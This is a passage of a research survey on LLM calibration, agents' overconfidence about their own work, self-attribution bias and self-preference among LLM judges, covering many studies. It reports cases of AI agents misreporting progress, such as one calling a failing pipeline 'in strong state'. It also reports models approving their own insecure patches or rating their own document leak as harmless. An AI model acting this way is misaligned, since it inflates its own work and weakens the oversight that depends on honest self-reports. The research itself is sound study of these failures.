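Models were less accurate near the end of their answers than near the start, but their confidence did not fall as much. When confidence was measured by average token probability, calibration error rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end. For example, calibration error would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 if a model stayed 90% confident while its accuracy fell from 70% to 40%.

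Binned recalibration can correct part of this error. It sorts the scores into groups and replaces each score with the share of units in its group that were correct in a separate set of labelled answers. After this, the calibration error was high at the very start of the answer but soon fell and stayed low for most of it. The method requires labelled answers to similar tasks, and it made ranking worse because all units in a group get the same score.

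The scoring rules probably account for some of the drift. SALT compares each unit of an answer with the unit in the same position in the correct answer. If a model leaves one word out of a list, every later word is in the wrong place and usually counts as an error. The model's confidence in those words may still be reasonable, since they do belong in the list. When Amit and colleagues allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, most of all in the logic task.

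Accuracy could decline because earlier mistakes cause later ones, or because a long answer is harder to continue even if everything so far is correct. The two normally occur together because longer answers contain more mistakes. Amit and colleagues separated them in the DNA task, where each letter of the output depends only on the matching letter of the input, so an early mistake never changes what the model should write next.

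Researchers cut off a model's answer at a certain point and edited the remaining text, replacing some correct units with wrong ones or some wrong units with correct ones. They kept the original question the same, had the model write the next unit again, and compared it with the one it had written after the unedited text.

Earlier mistakes did cause later ones. On average, a 10-point increase in the share of correct units in the whole preceding answer raised the chance of a correct next unit by about 3.7 points. The same increase in the last ten units raised it by about 1.9 points. Each figure is adjusted for the other. Inserting errors lowered the chance of a correct next unit by an average of 21 points, while correcting errors raised it by only 8.

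This supports the idea that earlier errors cause later ones in the clusters that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, because here the question and the position stay the same and only the earlier text changes. It also suggests repairing a long answer by correcting the first errors and then having the model rewrite what follows, instead of fixing each error separately.

Length also had an effect of its own. After adjusting for earlier mistakes, the chance of a correct next unit fell by about 43 points between the start and the longest answers, with 95% of the fall in the first 67 units. Amit and colleagues describe this effect as bounded and treat earlier mistakes as the main driver of failure, but the effect can still be large. Even if every earlier unit was correct, their statistical model predicts that the chance falls from 92% to about 23%. They did not vary length experimentally, so the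 estimated effect of length is less certain than that of earlier mistakes. It may also be specific to a long, repetitive sequence in which it is easy to lose one's place.

### Reasoning makes answers better and errors harder to find

Models that reason before answering made fewer mistakes on SALT, but their confidence was less useful for finding the mistakes that remained. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same size and design that answer directly. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 78% in relative terms. It also lowered AUROC, but the paper's main text puts the drop at 23% and an appendix gives a median of about 5%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step had a similar but weaker effect, and giving a reasoning model the same instruction lowered AUROC the most.

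The study measured confidence only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. One possible explanation is that a reasoning model has already worked out each number before it writes its answer and only has to copy it, so the token probabilities are close to 100% whether the number is right or wrong. Any uncertainty would show up earlier, when the model calculated the number.

Reasoning models were better calibrated, but only because they were right more often. A model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. Among models of equal accuracy, reasoning made no significant difference to calibration.

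It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary prose. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence formulas that worked best on SALT also worked best on two other benchmarks. The agreement was fairly good on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but weak on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many fields.

### Training a model to rate each claim

If a model's confidence doesn't separate its true claims from its false ones, training may improve it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them with phrases that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer and 5% named another, the summary would express strong confidence in the first. They then trained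 Llama on these summaries.

In a second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's text to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer. The reward is about −0.5 if that probability is 60% and −3.0 if it is 5%, so Llama is penalized heavily when its text makes the reader confident in a wrong answer. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about equally accurate.

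Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to state a confidence for every claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question, list the claims it could make, and give each a number between 0 and 1. The model first learns this format and how to write relevant, checkable claims. Next, it is shown pairs of lists with the same claims but different confidence numbers, and learns to prefer the list whose numbers better match a fact-checker's verdicts. Finally, training rewards correct claims but leaves the confidence numbers out of the update to avoid distorting them.

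The table shows AUROC on three sets of questions before and after training. The untrained models did not output a number for each claim, so Liu and Wang's baseline for them uses token probabilities.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (user questions) | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| LongFact (questions that call for many facts) | 0.591 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.625 |
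| Biography | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.513 | 0.672 |

The gains were modest. After training, every AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.68, so many false claims still received higher confidence than true ones. On biographies, Llama's AUROC fell slightly and its calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. Liu and Wang attribute the lower error before training to the model's uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. The labels came from an automatic fact-checker, whose mistakes probably make the AUROCs somewhat too low.

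Accuracy improved more, with the share of Llama's claims that were correct rising from 75% to 90% on LongFact and from 46% to 66% on biographies. Part of this gain probably comes from leaving out doubtful claims, which the reward encourages. A correct claim adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so stating a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. Users can also drop all claims below a confidence threshold of their choice, though this makes the answer less complete.

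Liu and Wang's attempt to train accuracy and confidence together shows why they kept the two apart. They used a single reward for correct claims and for confidence close to the truth. As more claims became correct, the model could earn a high reward by being confident in everything, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. AUROC reached only 0.62 on FactBench. The training method also compared whole answers containing different claims, so differences in how many claims were correct outweighed differences in how well the confidence scores matched the truth. Comparing answers with identical claims avoids this problem because only the confidence scores differ.

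According to Meyer and colleagues, LoVeC (2025) uses reinforcement learning to add a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, and ORCE (2026) also separates training for good answers from training for good confidence.

### Agents that overrate their own work

AI agents, which complete tasks through many actions such as editing files and running commands, face a similar problem when judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A new session of the same model then inspected the finished code, without running tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

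| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were much too high and hardly distinguished success from failure. Estimates made before any code was written had slightly higher AUROCs (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although they used less information. With only 100 tasks, these small differences may not be real, but they would be consistent with models tending to accept code that looks plausible. In one task, for example, the estimate rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% after it, but the code failed.

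Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its overconfidence. In one case, a one-line change meant to make a book identifier available in search results looked sensible, but the code failed. One reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of working, while the reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

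But the instruction can lower estimates without making them better informed. It lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates by about the same amount for correct code (11 points) as for incorrect code (12 points), a correction that anyone with some labelled results could have made with a formula. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for incorrect code, as they should if the review is useful, but the differences were not statistically significant.

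An agent can also rate its confidence in each action as it goes. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had five models do this in simulated shops, households and websites. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

Multiplying the confidence ratings for every step gives a score that shrinks with each step. Failed attempts at the household tasks took more steps, so this score could predict failure even if the ratings were uninformative. Its AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.96, but they were still 0.92 to 0.94 when Matsnev replaced the ratings with random numbers, and a score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99. The effect was weaker in the shopping tasks and small on the simulated websites. Multiplying the confidence of all the claims in a report would likewise give a long report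 a low score even if every claim were true.

Overconfidence can also stop an agent from looking for its mistakes. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent trying to improve a learning algorithm. The agent wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It had not run a basic comparison with that method. When results were poor, agents tended to blame their settings or too little training time instead of reconsidering their approach.

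A model's internal activity may predict its success better than its words do. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained small predictors on the internal representations of three open models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, working on command-line, database and programming tasks. These predictors were more accurate than methods based on the generated text. The approach needs no additional prompts or repeated attempts, but it needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

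## Why a model goes easier on text presented as its own

An agent may overrate its own code only because it can't see the flaws. To test whether authorship itself makes a judge more lenient, researchers keep the text the same and change only how they present it. A judge that rates the text higher when it is presented as the judge's own work has a self-attribution bias. Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model chooses its own answer over an equally good one by another author.

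### The same patch in three settings

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main experiment, a model received a bug report and the relevant files and wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the bug. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked.

The model rated the correctness of its patch out of 10 in three settings. In the fresh-context setting, the user sent the patch in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

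When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated a patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so equal leniency toward every patch would not have caused this drop. Suppose a judge gives two correct patches 9 and 7 and two incorrect ones 5 and 3. Adding a point to every score leaves the AUROC at 1. But if only the incorrect patches gain three points, they score 8 and 6, the 8 ranks above the correct patch with a 7, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Khullar and colleagues found that incorrect patches did gain more than correct ones.

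The size of the drop is more informative than the starting AUROC of 0.99. Kaddour and colleagues measured only 0.51 to 0.58 when new sessions of similar models inspected finished code, so the patches in this test were probably much easier to tell apart.

In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code that were meant to lead the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that contained a security flaw. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

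Letting Claude Sonnet 4 spend more tokens on reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. The researchers tried this with only this model and this kind of task. None of their tests covered the long, many-turn sessions where agents now do much of their work.

### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias almost completely. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. Across pairs of models, ratings were inflated mainly when the rater had actually written the code.

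Suppose a developer wants an agent to review each patch before submitting it. With caching, the cheapest way is to ask for a rating at the end of the same conversation. The developer tries this format on stored patches, finds that a threshold of 6 out of 10 stops nearly all the bad ones, and deploys it. The agent now rates patches it has just written, and some bad ones pass because it gives them a 7 instead of a 4. The developer could not have predicted this from the test on stored patches. In a fair test, the agent has to write the patches itself and rate them in the format it will use in practice.

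The cross-model result also helps explain the bias. The follow-up question often did not raise ratings of other models' code, which it should have done if it merely sounded less strict than the fresh prompt. The model must be responding to some sign that the text is its own, though the experiments do not identify that sign.

The rule has exceptions. In 200 prewritten scenarios involving phishing emails, fake virus warnings and similar hazards, ratings shifted even though the judge had not chosen the actions. With prewritten essays, average ratings moved one way for three models and the opposite way for the other seven.

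### Telling a judge who wrote the text

A sentence such as "you wrote this" affects a model's ratings much less than placing the text in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a fresh context and varied only the stated author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale.

A later study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that labels do matter. The researchers tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To remove any trace of writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Judges then rated the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each selection was labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and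 the label was false half the time.

All ten judges scored the same selection higher on average when it was labeled as their own, with a mean increase of 0.43 points. The true author made no significant difference, because Chae and colleagues had matched the selections for quality.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and half a point is about 5% of a ten-point scale. Both results fit a small but fairly consistent label effect. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect, 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, in a second test, which used research proposals. In that test, the "own" label raised ratings of novelty but lowered ratings of feasibility, so it does not make a judge more lenient on every criterion.

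Compared with scores for unlabelled selections, the "own" label added about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the "another language model" label subtracted about 0.28. Together, these shifts account for the 0.43-point difference. A developer who attributes the text to another model to avoid leniency may therefore get scores that are too low, while leaving the author out avoids both shifts.

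Attribution affects a model's answers and confidence as well as its ratings. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against an answer they had chosen. Every model abandoned its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when the prompt described the argument as the model's own earlier reasoning. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it before, although they had learned nothing new about the question.

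### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own answer that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured this by placing the same error in two positions. For example, if the question is what 1 + 1 is, the wrong answer 3 appears either in the user's message, which the model replies to, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continues.

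The benchmark has three sets of problems: trivial questions with wrong answers, school mathematics with errors that another model inserted, and harder mathematics with real errors from model-written solutions. The table shows how often models without reasoning training reached the right answer despite the error. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply plus "Wait" |
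|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the self-correction gap as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For the school mathematics averages, the gap is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, which means that they recover from an error in their own reply about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message, not that they miss 64.5% of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a gap of 41.4%. On the trivial questions, it was right 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply.

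Part of the gap may come from where the text appears in the conversation rather than from who supposedly wrote it. A user's message needs a reply, which gives the model a chance to object, but "The answer is 3" in the model's own turn already looks like a finished reply, so the model can just stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two effects. The models also had no instruction to check anything, so the test measures whether they correct errors spontaneously, not how they judge when asked.

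The gap is also much harder to demonstrate for errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have caught those errors in their own answers, but they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, which changing the presentation can't supply.

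### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui attributes the gap to training data. Developers train chat models on polished answers in which nobody makes a mistake and then notices it. In five common training sets of this kind, the median answer contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large training sets for reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

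To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, which shrank the gap by 76%. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%, while its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65% to 56%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking its work.

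Adding "Wait" reduced the gap by 89.3% without any training. A model that has just produced this word is likely to continue with a correction, because corrections usually follow it in text. But every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so these results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that reflects whether text is in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting Llama's activity towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 2% to 31%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so the word seems to work in some other way.

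Models with reasoning training had little or no gap on these problems, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. They don't always mention the correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models in DeepSeek's R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors inserted into their reasoning on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, they left the error in the text but still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B openly corrected errors more often, with 43% corrected in one set of problems and 82% in another.

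A model that can recover from errors while solving a problem can still be too lenient when it judges its finished work. GPT-5, a reasoning model, rated its own patches less accurately in the original conversation. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when a different model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when it had written the reasoning itself. However, the two sets of flawed reasoning were different, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to recognise however they are presented.

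The bias may disappear when the model is shown a specific correction. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four older, cheaper models write texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program found 85 drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a different model decided on the same edit in a new conversation.

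Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference is within the range of chance, with a 95% interval from 12.9 points lower for the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points higher. The comparison is rough because the other models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Still, models showed no sign of defending their own drafts. Judging an edit that adds a missing word leaves less room for leniency than rating a whole patch.

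### Reviewing in a fresh session

Researchers already disagreed before these experiments about whether a model can improve its answers without outside feedback. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no reliable evidence that models can do this in general tasks through prompting alone. They found that self-correction does work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale fine-tuning. Results were similar on *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, where five models without reasoning made 342 answers worse by revising them and 233 better.

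If the original conversation makes a model lenient, the obvious remedy is to ask for a review of the finished text in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 Korean texts (computer programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One program, for example, was supposed to count working days but included Saturdays.

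The same model reviewed every text in four ways. A program matched its findings to the planted errors by their location and wording.

| Review | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

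The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original session. It was not significantly better than a single review in that session or a fresh review that included the original request. An earlier version of the paper reported that the fresh review beat all three, but that result came from only the first of three runs. In the second run, a single review in the original session did better than the fresh one. Song also dropped one run of the original-session review because its records could not be verified.

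The comparison is less certain because reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English. Using English may have helped the model reason, but it made the model's findings harder to match to the Korean descriptions of the errors.

These results look much weaker than the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 in the coding test, but the two experiments measure different things. Song planted the errors, so the reviewer was not judging its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is usually weak in such cases. Finding and listing errors is also a different task from giving a rating. A fair test of fresh review would use long texts with errors the model made itself, which are much harder to label than planted ones.

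Reviewing again does not help much even in a fresh session. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same 30 texts, compared one fresh review with three kinds of two-round review. In the best of these, the reviewer asked questions after the first round and saw the answers before the second. This raised sensitivity from 53% to 61%, but it also raised false alarms per text from 5.2 to 8.5 and lowered F1 from 0.38 to 0.30. (All the scores are higher than in the first study because the matching program had improved.) The second round found about one new error for every nine false alarms it added. Song suggests that a reviewer asked for new errors invents some once it has found the obvious ones.

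The scoring exaggerates the harm somewhat because it penalizes the reviewer for repeated findings, most of which a program could remove. Without that penalty, one round still scores higher, with an F1 of about 0.41 compared with 0.37 for the best two-round version, based on the average counts. A developer who can easily check false alarms might still prefer two rounds.

Earlier turns in a session can also affect how a model judges text that it did not write in that session. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that a model checked a solution more leniently after finding and repairing an error in a different solution than it did in an empty conversation. A developer checking many solutions should therefore start a new session for each one.

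A fresh session removes the influence of the conversation but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), checking by the same model helps because the checker has a narrower task and better information. It can compare several attempts at the same problem, look up a particular source or repeat a calculation. Errors can still survive if the model doesn't think to check for them or if the available evidence can't settle the question. The reviewers tested by Kaddour and colleagues also used new sessions, and they still greatly overestimated how often the code worked.

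## Do models favour their own answers over equally good ones?

A fresh session removes the signs that a text is the judge's own work, but the judge may still favour it. This bias is hard to measure, because a strong model often has good reason to choose its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, which may partly reflect quality, since the other seven judges also ranked its answers near the top. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing ones, but it may still be biased, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

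Another difficulty is that a judge too weak to solve a problem will probably also struggle to see that its own answer is wrong. It may then choose that answer about half the time by guessing, and it might do the same with anyone else's wrong answer.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues split a judge's measured bias into two parts. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's. Let *A* be the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better according to the reference labels. Let *L* be the average probability it gives to its own answer in those comparisons, and *W* the average in the rest, where its own answer is worse. Its overall preference for its own answers is *AL* + (1 − *A*)*W*. Subtracting the share it deserves, *A*, gives

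bias = (1 − *A*)*W* − *A*(1 − *L*).

The first term is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives to its own answers when they are worse. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it withholds from its own answers when they are better. With *A* = 0.6, *L* = 0.9 and *W* = 0.45, unearned credit is 0.18 and unrecognised merit is 0.06, so the bias is 0.12. The judge votes for itself 72% of the time when it should do so 60% of the time.

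The two terms can cancel. If *L* were 0.7 in this example, the bias would be zero, even though the judge would give itself 45% of the votes in comparisons it should lose. Researchers therefore focus on *W*. But a judge that guesses has a *W* of 0.5 without favouring itself, so *W* alone can't show self-preference either.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues added a control for guessing. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and found other models' answers that were also worse than that competitor's. The judge then compared each one with the competitor's answer. If it votes for its own losing answers 45% of the time and other models' losing answers 40% of the time, only the 5-percentage-point difference is self-preference.

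Applying the control to four earlier studies, including Panickssery and colleagues' (2024) experiments on news summaries, removed on average 89.6% of the self-preference measured with the earlier methods. The paper's main text attributes this 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and its conclusion puts the share above the control at 10.4%. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that 89.6% is the share that survived the control.

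Judges varied widely around this average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of the vote, and 19 points of that remained after the control. Gemma 2 9B gave its own wrong answers 34% of the vote and other models' wrong answers 6 points more. After the control, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the paper's main results showed significant self-preference.

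Judges that favoured other models' wrong answers also raise the average reduction, because they count as reductions of more than 100%. On competition mathematics, the average reduction was 98.8%, although Qwen2.5-72B kept a bias of 20 points. Some of the results that lost significance are just imprecise. Qwen2.5-7B had a bias of 9 points on the same problems, but only 29 wrong answers to test. The control shows that earlier studies greatly overestimated self-preference, but it doesn't show that any particular judge's bias is a tenth of the original figure.

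Two wrong answers may also differ in how convincing they are. When the researchers used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own answer, the results were similar but less precise. Most of the judges were models released in 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how large the bias is today.

### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models with a different control, which keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. For each answer, they calculated

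rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own model.

The table shows the results for the physicians' questions. The two columns of ranks are calculated from the study's published averages. Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do.

| Model | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Rank bias | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
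|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The bias varied much more between judges than between medical specialties.

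Poor judging could explain some of the smaller values. A judge that ranks partly at random places every answer closer to the middle, which raises an answer that deserves to come last. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, so they could show a small positive bias for this reason alone. Random ranking can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because the other judges already placed its answers near the middle and Sol moved them almost to the top.

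A model may also apply the same medical opinions when it writes and when it judges. If it learned in training to favour a certain test as the first step for chest pain, it will recommend that test in its own answer and reward answers that do the same. That opinion could be correct, but the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known how often a model was right to rank its own answer higher.

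GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It probably scores strictly in general. Comparing raw scores from different judges can therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

A third method compares answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

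Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open model, chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

Unlike the medical study, this method could make LongCat look biased when it is judging well. If the two scoring models missed a real strength in LongCat's answers, every good judge would choose those answers more often than the baseline. Checking this would require other judges' verdicts on the same pairs. The negative results could likewise come from answers that the scoring models overrated.

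### Self-preference when a program can check the answer

Precise criteria might be expected to remove self-preference, since they leave less room for opinion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this with 12 models that judged one another's outputs and their own. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed and calculated

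ratio = (share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes) / (average share for unrelated models).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Unrelated models come from other families. A family is a set of models from one developer with a shared design and similar training, such as the Gemma models.

One objective test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were significantly above it. The other objective test used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge had to decide whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. Most judges had ratios significantly above 1 on this test, and GPT-5's was 20.

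The ratio does not measure a judge's overall accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct. Its ratio is large partly because it wrongly passed only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed, and dividing by such a small rate gives a large number. But it also passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed (128 of 337). Its own failures made up only about one in 200 of the verdicts, so they barely affected its overall accuracy. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of only 1.17, but it passed 79% of the tests that its own code had failed and 68% of those that other models' code had failed.

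A strong coding model's rare mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak one's. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's. One likely reason is that a model that misreads a problem when writing code misreads it the same way when judging, so it accepts code that shares its misunderstanding and rejects code with a different one.

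The ratio of 20 is also less precise than its published interval of 17 to 25 suggests. Each problem has about 32 tests, so the 337 failures come from a limited number of programs. If GPT-5 wrongly judges a program correct, it will probably mark many of that program's failed tests as passed, but the calculation treats the tests as independent.

Self-preference also changed scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations used in the tests of criterion interference. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five large models and corrected for the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high, and GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points too high. The two Llama judges showed no such bias.

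Gemma 3 4B's weakness as a judge can't fully explain why it favours Gemma models. Weak judges tend to give all answers similar scores, which helps low-scoring models. But Gemma 3 4B gave the larger Gemma 3 12B and 27B an extra 8.5 and 5.8 points, and gave almost nothing extra to Llama 4 Maverick, which had a lower true score than any of the three Gemma models.

On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers much more when choosing between two answers than when scoring one at a time. Judging each criterion in a separate prompt led to slightly more self-preference than judging the whole list together, so using separate prompts to reduce the halo effect does not necessarily reduce self-preference.

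### Does the bias grow with length?

Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's own outputs into four groups by length. On the programming problems, the ratio was 0.9 for the shortest group and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it had no trend. Harder programming problems usually need longer programs, so difficulty could explain much of the increase on those problems.

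Ansari and colleagues varied length more directly. They had each model play the doctor in 200 simulated eight-turn consultations, then cut the same conversations to two, four and six turns. The average rank bias stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 positions at all four lengths, with no significant trend. Individual models differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol's bias rising from 0.77 at two turns to 1.20 at eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falling from 1.05 to 0.65.

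They also compared each model's longer answers with its usual ones. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank bias 0.54 positions lower on the single questions, but 0.24 to 0.33 positions higher in the consultations. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of whatever made the model write more. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) used summaries of matched length. The one model that judged its own work showed no self-preference, though the test could have missed a small effect.

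There is no good evidence that self-preference generally grows with length. It can still matter more in a long answer, because the judge's random mistakes partly cancel out but a consistent bias towards one author does not.

### Familiar wording, self-recognition and shared training

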